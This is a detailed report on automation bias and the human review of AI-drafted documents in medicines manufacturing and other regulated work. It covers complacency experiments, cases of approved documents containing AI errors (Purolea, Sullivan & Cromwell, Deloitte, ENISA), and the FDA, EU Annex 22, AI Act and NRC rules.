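In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis from the aid, then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had checked incompletely. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have been consistent with the aid's diagnosis,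 but it had been much too low. Only one of the 11 had knowingly accepted the diagnosis despite the contradictory evidence, and he couldn't give a clear reason for it. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four failed the same memory test.

Manzey and colleagues compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people look at something and don't notice it. They also cite a simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens in which pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode and still got the mode wrong. The numbers are small, and failing to recall a reading does not prove that the person never took it in. Even so, the people who caught the error worked slowly and those who missed it remembered the readings poorly, and both findings suggest that some people looked without seeing. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, Manzey's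 group found that most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely, so the share who look without seeing probably varies with the task and the people.

The result weakens the convenient evidence that companies get from document systems, which can log that a reviewer opened the source record, scrolled to the last page and clicked "verified". Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have had a perfect log of this kind. Such a log can show that a record went unchecked, provided nobody opened it and it was available nowhere else. When someone did open the record, the log shows only that the person had the chance to find the error.

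Timing reviewers on ordinary, mostly correct drafts would probably not show which reviewers are inattentive. While the aid was right, students who would later miss the error spent as long on each reading as students who would catch it. Their times differed only when there was an error to find. Asking students what the record had shown separated the two groups far better. A supervisor could ask the reviewer of the mixing-tank report a similar question, such as what the highest temperature in the log was and when it occurred.

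### Is it rational to check so little?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators supervise industrial plants, objected to the way researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will rarely look at a very reliable system, and will therefore miss some failures.

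A small calculation shows the force of this. Let p be the chance that a statement in a draft is wrong, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking the statement. Assuming that a check always finds the error, it pays for itself only when

p × L > c

Suppose a check takes $10 of staff time and a particular kind of error costs $2,000 to fix later. Checking is worthwhile if more than one statement in 200 is wrong. If the tool improves until only one in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who considers only cost should stop checking statements of that kind. She will then miss nearly all the remaining errors and have a very low detection rate, even though she judged the tool correctly. A wrong quantity in a master production record might lead to a recall or an injured patient, so by the same calculation she should check it every time.

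This objection applies to the 33% in the 1993 experiment. One can't say how much of the shortfall was complacency without knowing how often an ideal observer would have looked at the gauges while flying and managing fuel. Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to measure how often people look and compare it with the best possible rate. They called behaviour that matches that rate "eutactic".

Manzey's group built such a standard in 2008, in experiments with J. Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper, and used it again in the 2012 work. They listed beforehand the smallest set of readings needed to tell whether the aid's diagnosis of each spacecraft fault was right. Simple faults needed two readings, and moderately complex ones needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. They measured complacency as the share of this list that a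 person left out.

By that standard, people were only slightly complacent while the aid was working. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks for simple faults, 93.1% for moderate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. Over the session they opened steadily fewer readings that were useful but unnecessary, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as learning to check efficiently. Someone who counted only clicks might have mistaken this decline for complacency.

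The standard answers part of Moray's objection. It measures checking directly and distinguishes skipping a needless check from skipping a necessary one. But it assumes that every diagnosis deserved a full check, because the experimenters had told people to make one. It does not compare the time and effort a check takes with the likelihood and consequences of an error, and a student with other tasks to do might reasonably have disagreed with the instruction. In regulated work that assumption is often easier to defend. If a procedure requires a second person to verify a quantity, the company has already decided that the check is worth the effort, and a reviewer who skips it has checked too little, however good the drafts are.

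The effort of checking is a weaker excuse for the students who found and opened the right readings but didn't take in what they showed. They had already done nearly all the work of the check and gained nothing from it.

### Does experience help?

Pilots and X-ray readers made these errors in their own fields, so knowledge of the subject clearly does not prevent them. The 2010 review concludes that complacency affects novices and experts alike, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It reaches much the same conclusion about automation bias, which it finds in teams as well as individuals and considers resistant to training and instructions. (Whether a second crew member or reviewer helps therefore needs evidence of its own.)

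Experts can do worse with a faulty aid than with none. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wing or the tail. Correct advice greatly increased the number of right decisions. Pilots given wrong advice did worse than those with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. In Manzey's first experiment, by contrast, people accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid gave only the diagnosis, added a list of actions or offered to carry them out.

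People may also lose expertise while automation does the work. After three sessions with an aid, the students in Manzey's experiment returned to managing faults by hand. Their ability to diagnose faults had improved with practice in every group. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at stabilising the system themselves, while the others had improved. The experiment lasted only hours, so it provides little evidence about a reviewer who has not written an investigation report since 2024.

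People also differ in how well they monitor automation. Gawron describes a study in which Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues measured the "complacency potential" of 40 students with a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to automation. Students with high scores were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand. The scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with those on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may measure inattention as much as trust in machines, and it would be a weak basis for choosing reviewers.

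### The first failure

Many researchers have thought that people are most likely to miss an automation's first failure and become more alert afterwards. Manzey's second experiment supports this. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had encountered one earlier failure. If the effect is general, reviewers are most likely to miss an error when a tool has no record of failure, and an obvious remedy to test is exposing them to failures during training.

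Other results suggest that seeing automation fail doesn't always make people rely on it less. In the 1993 experiment, the automation failed repeatedly, and people with the constant routine still missed most of the failures. Victor Riley, whose experiments Gawron summarises, gave students an optional aid for sorting letters from numbers, and the proportion who used it did not fall after it failed. In his follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

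The findings may differ partly because participants did not always learn that the automation had failed. In Manzey's simulation, a wrong repair left a red warning light on, and the student had to keep the system stable by hand until the right repair was complete, so nobody could overlook having been misled. In the 1993 experiment, someone who missed a malfunction might never learn of it, and an unnoticed failure could not make them more careful. This doesn't explain Riley's pilots, who may have had other reasons for keeping the aid, such as the work it saved them.

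Document review, like the 1993 experiment, provides no feedback, so a tool might make ten serious errors while the reviewer still believes it has made none.

### From gauges to documents

The percentages from these experiments are not reliable estimates of what reviewers in a factory will miss. The experimenters chose failures to fit a session of an hour or two. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, while a factory's drafts might be wrong much more or much less often, depending on the tool and the records it receives. Many participants were students, and Manzey and colleagues point out that people in their laboratory had only hours to form habits that take months or years to form at work.

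In the 1993 experiment, people caught almost every failure when monitoring was their only task, so a reviewer may catch more errors if she closes her email and reads one report at a time. It is uncertain how much this helps, because reading a report itself involves several tasks. She has to follow the argument, judge whether the corrective action is adequate and notice what is missing, all of which compete for her attention with comparing figures against the temperature log. An error in a report can also be harder to notice than an engine gauge in the red zone, which is obvious to anyone who looks at it. A reviewer can easily read past "confirmed cause" even with the chemist's "probable cause" open on the next screen.

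The experiments with advice seem likely to transfer best to the review of AI drafts, because their tasks are close to what a reviewer does with a deviation report. The X-ray readers examined a still image for something that an aid had failed to mark, and Manzey's students compared a confident explanation with data they had to open themselves. Neither task involved several pages of fluent prose, which could make errors harder to find or, if it bores the reader, easier to skip. Only trials with language models can measure these effects.

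## AI-drafted documents that were approved with errors in them

In the first FDA enforcement case about AI-written documents in a medicines factory, the agency said the firm had not reviewed them. The firm, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, made homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025, and on 2 April 2026 the agency sent its owner a warning letter, a formal list of violations that the company must answer within 15 working days. In the same period, a law firm, a consultancy and an EU agency, all with far more expertise than Purolea, also issued AI-assisted documents containing errors. Two of the three say that a review took place.

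### Purolea

According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm's owner told investigators that she used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. An error in any of these documents can recur in every batch.

The FDA objected to the firm's failure to check that the documents were "accurate and actually compliant with CGMP", not to its use of AI. It called the failure a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's approval of such documents.

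The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which means showing with evidence that a production process reliably gives a product that meets its specification. When they told the owner so, she replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent never told her. (Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, puts a snappier version of this reply in quotation marks, but the letter only paraphrases her.)

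Her reply describes an omission error. The X-ray readers who passed over unmarked cancers made a similar mistake, but they knew what a cancer looks like and had the image in front of them. The owner had nothing comparable to check, and a set of procedures without a validation plan seems complete to anyone who doesn't know it should contain one.

For that reason, the owner would probably not have noticed the missing validation even if she had read every procedure and checked the quantities herself. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer whom Eglovitch (2026) interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, took the same view of the firm, saying that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". Richardson also called the AI-written material completely inaccurate, which goes further than the FDA's letter, where the agency does not identify any false statements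 in those documents.

The letter says that an "authorized" person from the quality unit must clear whatever an AI agent produces. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later asked for an "expert" person. The difference matters at Purolea because the owner had the authority to approve anything but, by her own account, did not know the rules.

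Purolea is a less clear case of complacency, because the firm seems to have checked very little, with or without AI. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis without finding out whether the suppliers' tests were reliable, a kind of overreliance that can occur without AI. Investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-bay door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside.

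James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, thinks the case stands out because its problems came from replacing people with software. This may be true of the missing validation, but it doesn't explain the leaves. The letter also doesn't show that the owner would have learned about validation without AI. The AI plausibly enabled her to produce a set of documents at all. Someone who knows little about GMP and tries to write a master production record without it is likely to get stuck, and may then hire a person who knows the rules.

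Purolea has stopped making drugs and has committed to stop distributing them. Some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates when the FDA wrote to the firm, so the agency asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. The FDA also found that two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs, a violation unrelated to the use of AI to draft documents.

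NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The letter appears to be the first about AI in making medicines. But it is a single case involving a firm with very basic failings, so it is weak evidence about a large manufacturer whose trained reviewers do read the drafts.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

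Sullivan & Cromwell is a leading American law firm whose clients include OpenAI. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, told the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors.

Sullivan & Cromwell's letter *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) describes two safeguards that failed to keep false citations out of a motion. The first was the firm's AI policy. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use the AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. Lawyers were trained to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation that came from an AI program. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The second safeguard was the firm's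 ordinary review of legal citations, which does not depend on anyone admitting to using AI. That review also failed to find the false citations.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections, but the firm does not attribute all of them to AI. Its schedule has 42 entries, 21 for the motion and 21 for related filings. The firm does not believe that AI caused any of the errors in the related filings. It adds that some of the errors in the motion also seem to have come wholly or partly from manual work, but it doesn't say which.

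The errors corrected in the motion include wrong page and volume numbers, and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. One correction changes the volume, page and year of a single citation. To catch errors like these, a lawyer has to open each case and find the page.

The 21 corrections in the other filings may be more informative about the review. They include wrong paragraph numbers, a misquoted procedural rule, and a passage that confuses a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a different rule. If people made these mistakes, the review also missed human errors, and it might have missed the hallucinations no matter who or what had written the draft. Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law piece, suspects that lawyers go over AI output with "a slightly lighter red pen". That would be complacency, and it may well have happened here, but he says he doesn't know how automated the firm's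 work was. The letter doesn't give the number of errors the review caught, so nobody outside the firm can calculate the review's detection rate.

Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Dietderich learned of them a week after the filing and called to thank the firm's lawyers and apologise. A court filing goes to other parties in the case, who often want it to be wrong, and manufacturers have no real equivalent of this check.

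Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over AI-assisted briefs. One had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three signed them without checking, so their signatures could have given the false impression that all four had read them.

### Deloitte

A manufacturer may learn more from Deloitte's case, because the AI had a small clerical task and the right material for it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy in December 2024 to examine the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

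DEWR had agreed to one use of generative AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) described two more uses, both from just before it issued the report. Staff asked an AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case. They also gave it the complete source list and the draft citations, and asked it to complete and format the citations to a style guide. A company ranking tasks by risk would probably put formatting references among the safest.

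The published report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote, citing one of them on five pages. It also cited a law journal article that does not seem to exist. These details come from a journalist's enquiry to the department, which appears in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Deloitte investigated and confirmed that the AI tools had introduced errors into the citations. The shortened court case summary in the body of the report also contained errors.

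A fourth reference in the enquiry is to a real article by Terry Carney, which the report cited under the wrong title. According to the enquiry, the report also used the article to support a recommendation on system design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, correcting the title is not enough, and someone has to read the article to check what it supports. When Deloitte sent its revised report in September, it listed corrected references, a rewritten case summary and edits for clarity, and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. It did not list any claim withdrawn for lack of a source. Perhaps every claim had other support, but a reader may fairly ask what now supports a sentence that originally relied on a nonexistent book.

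Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In early September it wrote that staff had been trained to check AI output against source material, and that a review before publication had corrected some errors but not all. In October its chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Both accounts can be true if somebody checked the citations less thoroughly than the firm's procedure required. A partial review could be worse than it sounds, because a reviewer who has already fixed several bad references may feel that she has dealt with the problem.

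A welfare academic noticed the references and took them to the *Australian Financial Review*, whose journalist contacted DEWR on 22 August. By then the department had paid the last instalment without noticing anything wrong. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause, but DEWR said Deloitte's staff had mentioned only poorly transcribed citations, not AI. The cause matters because someone correcting the report who blames bad transcription will check the footnotes but not the passage that a language model also shortened.

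Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that followed, and DEWR published the corrected report on 3 October. According to a notice in DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another version replaced it on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". The notice doesn't list the corrections, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

Reports of the refund differ. DEWR's letter of 8 September demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to a party press release, the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). iAfrica gives the refund as $290,000. That is about what A$440,000 was worth in US dollars at the time, so somebody may have mistaken the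 price of the whole contract for the refund. The government's own figure is the one to use. (It is a wrong number in a published article, and nobody needs AI to explain it.)

### ENISA

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has admitted that two reports it published in October and November 2025 contained AI-hallucinated sources, according to iAfrica. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

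Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found the errors in the EU cyber agency's reports. Heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports – and gets caught* says that many passages struck them as inconclusive, so they clicked on the source links, and a large number did not work. So many dead links in a recent report called for an explanation, although a dead link does not prove that a source was invented, since websites often move their pages.

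Little is publicly known about how the reports were reviewed. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, wrote on LinkedIn that there had been no mandatory verification step and no check of where sources came from, but a critic's post is weak evidence of an agency's internal procedures. Even a small random check would probably have found an error. Of the 492 footnotes, 26 (about 5%) were bad, so someone who picked 20 at random and tried to open each source would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad one. Checking 45 would have raised the chance above 90%. This assumes that the checker would recognise a bad source on trying to open it, which is usually easy if the source does not exist.

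### Filings to safety regulators

There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a compliance filing containing an AI-drafted error reached a medicines, medical device, nuclear, aviation or chemicals regulator. Purolea comes closest, but its AI-written documents were internal and had not been submitted to anyone. Investigators learned about them on site.

This absence is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because much of what a company sends to a regulator is confidential. If an FDA assessor notices that a stability figure in an application doesn't match the attached data, she can ask the company about it and get a corrected page. Neither has any reason to announce the correction, and the company may not know, or may not mention, that a language model wrote the sentence. Even in the public copy of the Purolea letter, the FDA has removed the words that presumably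 identified the AI agent.

It is also possible that few companies have yet let AI draft the parts of a filing where an error would matter, or that their reviewers catch the errors. Public information is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why public cases are mostly about citations

The public AI failures of law firms, consultancies and government bodies are remarkably similar. iAfrica lists several more. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after a civil rights group wrote that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were hallucinations. A US government report on children's health cited nonexistent studies in May 2025. A Deloitte healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also contained false citations. These cases could suggest that inventing sources is the main error language models make.

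A selection effect could produce the same pattern. An error becomes public only if somebody outside the organisation notices it, and some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can search online for a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, and Crawford can say that she never wrote it. But if a deviation report states that a mixing tank reached 29°C when the log shows 31°C, only someone with access to the log on the company's server could know. If the report leaves out a second batch that went through the same tank, even someone with the log might not notice unless they also checked the production schedule.

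A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a large set of approved documents contains 1,000 errors, of which only 100 are invented citations.

| Kind of error | Number of errors | Chance that an outsider notices | Errors that become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Wrong figure | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Missing content | 300 | 1% | 3 |

Of the 65 errors that become public, 50 are invented citations. They make up 77% of the public cases but only 10% of the errors. In general, a kind of error that accounts for a share *s* of all errors, and that outsiders notice with probability *d*, has a share of the public cases equal to

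s × d ÷ (the sum of s × d over all kinds)

One could estimate the true mix of errors from the public cases if *d* were known for each kind. Nobody knows it for wrong figures or missing content, because the errors that no outsider noticed cannot be counted.

The Purolea omission is an exception, but it is consistent with the argument. FDA investigators found it because they knew that the law requires process validation and went into the factory to look for it. No one could have discovered from the firm's labels that the validation was missing.

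After someone finds an error, people still have to decide whether AI was responsible. An invented book looks like the work of a language model. The US children's health report even contained web addresses with "oaicite" attached, which many people take as a sign of ChatGPT. A wrong temperature looks like a typing mistake, and a missing test looks like an oversight, so people may record AI errors of these kinds as human ones.

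Human errors can also look like AI errors. The corrections that Sullivan & Cromwell believes were not the result of AI use include two references to human rights reports, one from the United Nations and one from Amnesty International. Each correction keeps the main title and replaces the subtitle. Near-correct AI references look much like this, and a suspicious reader could easily have counted both as hallucinations. Above the Law treats them as ordinary human slips.

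The cases also can't show how often AI-drafted documents contain errors. Above the Law mentions Damien Charlotin's catalogue of more than a thousand court cases involving AI hallucinations, but nobody has counted how many AI-assisted documents lawyers have filed.

Training reviewers only on these cases would teach them to look up references, which is worth doing when a draft cites a validation report or a published standard. But a typical deviation report has few references, and most of its statements concern times, temperatures, batch numbers and what people did. If the tool gets one of those wrong, an academic or opposing lawyer is unlikely to report the error.

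## Deciding which documents AI may draft and who must approve them

A manufacturer can decide where to allow AI drafting by asking what the document will be used for once someone signs it, how much harm an undetected error could cause, and how soon the error would come to light. These questions are a better guide than how simple the task sounds. Formatting references looked like a clerical task at Deloitte, but it put invented books into a government report.

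### Sorting by function, harm and time to discovery

Most documents in a medicines factory do at least one of four things:

- **Instruct production.** Master production records, specifications and cleaning procedures belong here. An error recurs in every batch until someone corrects the document.
- **Record what happened.** A batch production record or a laboratory notebook usually concerns one batch, but everyone who later investigates that batch relies on it.
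- **Assert facts to a regulator.** Compliance filings belong here.
- **Help staff internally.** Nobody makes or releases a medicine on the strength of a meeting summary or a list of search results.

A deviation report can serve several functions at once. For example, it may record that a mixing tank ran four degrees too warm and also instruct the maintenance team to replace a type of valve every six months. A company can classify each section of such a report separately. If it can't separate the functions, it should apply the strictest treatment to the whole report.

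The tasks also need narrow definitions. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, warns against approving a use as broad as "deviation management". Finding and summarising old deviations that may be related is a different task from determining the probable root cause, even with the same model and the same records, so good results on the first task do not establish that a tool can do the second.

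The company should next consider the worst plausible error in the document and what would reveal it. Suppose a draft specification allows 0.5% of an impurity where the correct limit is 0.05%. The laboratory would test each batch against the wrong limit and pass batches with too much of the impurity, perhaps for years. If a cleaning procedure tells the operator to open a valve the machine doesn't have, she will discover the error the first time she tries. But the same procedure might also give the wrong detergent strength, which nobody would notice just by following it, so the company should judge the procedure by the error that would take longest to discover.

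Many companies rank risks by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three. A wrong impurity limit might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, and a wrong date in a meeting summary 2 × 6 × 4 = 48. The wrong date ranks as the greater risk because staff guessed that the tool rarely gets limits wrong and that a reviewer would probably notice if it did. A company that has just bought a drafting tool has no measurements to support either guess. Severity and time to discovery are easier to judge then, since they depend mostly on the factory's own processes and tests.

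The company can then give each document, or each section, one of three permissions:

- **People write it** if a single error could affect every batch, or if the document is the first record of a fact, so that no earlier source exists to check it against.
- **AI may word it from records that staff supply** if an error could do serious harm but a reviewer can check each statement against a source record.
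- **AI may draft it freely** if an error would do little harm or would surface before anyone acted on it.

A permission should also name the site and the use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation, which the quality team then approved. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. It searched for words such as "sterile" and, finding none, rated every deviation there low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it. Bhandari and the client found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses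 the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

### Why records of events need people and instruments

A language model can't supply the facts in a record of events. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA asks for data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate, which the industry abbreviates to ALCOA. If a model fills a gap in a batch record with "The operator noticed the high temperature at 14:20" when nobody wrote down a time, the entry doesn't meet that standard.

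The sentence isn't attributable, because the operator never made that statement, and it isn't contemporaneous, because the model wrote it hours after the event. The original information is in the temperature log and whatever the operator entered at the tank. Nobody can tell whether 14:20 is accurate. The sentence is legible, which is the only one of the five properties a model can supply by itself.

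21 CFR 211.100(b) requires staff to document production steps when they perform them. If they leave out the time of a step, an entry that a model writes that evening does not replace the missing one, even if the time it gives is correct. An honest record would state that nobody noted the time.

A model can still help with the writing around a record. The revision of the EU's documentation rules in the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* allows documents to be text, images, video or audio, provided they stay complete and readable throughout their life. An operator standing at the tank could dictate what she sees. The company would keep the recording as the original, and she would check and sign the transcript before moving on. A model could later summarise the transcript for the deviation report, because the reviewer could check the summary against the signed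 transcript.

### What the American rules require

Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. 21 CFR 211.100(a) also requires the "appropriate organizational units" to draft, review and approve production procedures, and the quality unit to review and approve them. A production department therefore can't leave the quality unit to find the errors in an AI draft that the department hasn't read.

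Neither provision mentions AI. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that this omission does not prohibit using AI and that companies should justify and control it as they would anything else under GMP. The Purolea letter is consistent with that view. But 211.100(a) makes the department responsible for the drafting too. The safest way to meet that duty is to have someone who could have written the procedure work through the AI draft before the quality unit sees it.

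The FDA has not clarified how thorough the review must be. Until it does, quality unit staff who may be held responsible for a violation have little reason to check less. National Law Review suggests that a standard that requires less review as a tool proves more reliable could encourage better tools.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions mostly does not cover the drafting of filings. Its scope excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as writing a submission, provided that the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The guidance covers AI that produces information or data about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it sets out seven steps for companies to assess whether a model is credible for a defined use. In this assessment, the model's risk depends on how much it influences a decision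 and how serious a wrong decision would be.

That proviso leaves some uncertainty. A model that writes the introduction to a stability section is probably outside the guidance, while one that calculates the shelf life is probably within it. A drafting tool that miscopies a stability result is harder to classify, and the company can't know beforehand that it will make that error. The company is responsible for the figure either way, so the exclusion only spares it the seven steps.

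At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked European regulators which uses of generative AI in submissions are acceptable and whether companies should disclose them. The regulators replied that they had no current position, according to the European Medicines Agency's summary notes (EMA, 2026).

### Europe's proposed ban

In July 2025 European regulators published a draft of *Annex 22*, a new annex on AI to the EU's GMP guidelines. EMA's inspectors' group wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines regulators. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other applications, qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

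The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Drapeau explains this limit by saying that test results are good evidence of later performance only if the system in use is close enough to the one the company tested. Making a language model's answers repeatable would remove only one of the obstacles he lists, and the others would remain. A company often can't show that its test documents were absent from the model's training text. The model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text and may not describe how it reached that answer. The probability it assigns to a word doesn't measure how likely the sentence is to be true. A supplier can also change the model without the company noticing.

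The draft annex doesn't list which documents count as critical. The annex is about critical applications, and section 3.3 deals with models that feed a decision made by a human operator, so the inspectors evidently didn't think that human approval makes a use non-critical. This weakens the argument that no AI draft has a direct impact because a person always approves it. On the inspectors' reading, language models should not write master production records but may write meeting summaries. Companies and inspectors could reasonably disagree about deviation reports.

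Under section 3.3, if a company tests a model that the annex allows less because a person makes the final decision, it should also monitor that person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the person may have to review every output. Bhandari sees this as a trade in which the company tests the model less and the reviewer more. He thinks testing the reviewer is harder, because most teams have much more practice at testing software.

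The consultation closed in October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments. A main objection was that the guidance should not prohibit specific technologies outright (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafting group would have to decide whether to focus on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, rather than on whether its output is deterministic.

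EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In its *Good manufacturing practice* notice, EMA asked how reliably guardrails, such as automatic checks of a model's output, can stop fabricated data, and whether human oversight is still sufficient once they are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics on the open first day to speakers from industry and professional associations. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. EMA expected a report from the workshop, but none appears to be public.

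In February EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports a compatible date from the inspectors' work plan, under which the final text goes to the European Commission by the end of 2026. On 4 November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. The ban is therefore a proposal that may never take effect, and a company choosing a drafting tool has to plan for both outcomes.

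### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual among legal texts in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of this bias. According to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

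Neither list seems to include drafting GMP documents. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and the product laws in Annex I include those on machinery and medical devices but not medicines. A tool that only drafts deviation reports would therefore not normally be high-risk. It might become high-risk if the factory also used it to rate operators by how many mistakes they make, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

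A manufacturer could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily, but making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard, as Skitka's experiment with forewarned students showed. The power to disregard or reverse an output helps a reviewer more, provided her managers accept her using it.

### Nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the content of licence documents more than how companies write them. 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information that a company gives the NRC, or must keep under NRC rules, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. A significant omission is therefore a violation even if every sentence in the document is true.

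The NRC also requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, under Appendix B to the same part of its rules. When AI is used, the engineer who wrote the prompt and accepted the result arguably counts as the designer, so a different engineer must verify the design. Developers have begun to use AI for such documents. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's technology to generate the engineering and safety analysis reports that go into licence applications.

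A rule of this kind lets a company choose its tools and holds the company responsible for the result. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it doesn't help a company such as a nuclear operator decide which documents are too dangerous to draft with AI.

### A ban or permission by risk

The main argument for a ban is that human review is a weak check. In the experiments, trained people accepted wrong advice even when the evidence against it was in front of them, and the people who approved Bhandari's deviation ratings had no reason to doubt any single rating. IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, wants the draft annex relaxed, but its *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) acknowledges an inherent risk that human oversight will erode and suggests that automation bias may be more common with models whose output resembles a person's.

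A ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask whether a language model wrote a master production record and may find the answer in the system's logs, but she can't easily find out whether the person who approved it was paying attention. In some cases, a ban also adds little work. A factory may use one master record for hundreds of batches, so a model that saves a day of drafting saves only a few minutes per batch, while risking an error in all of them.

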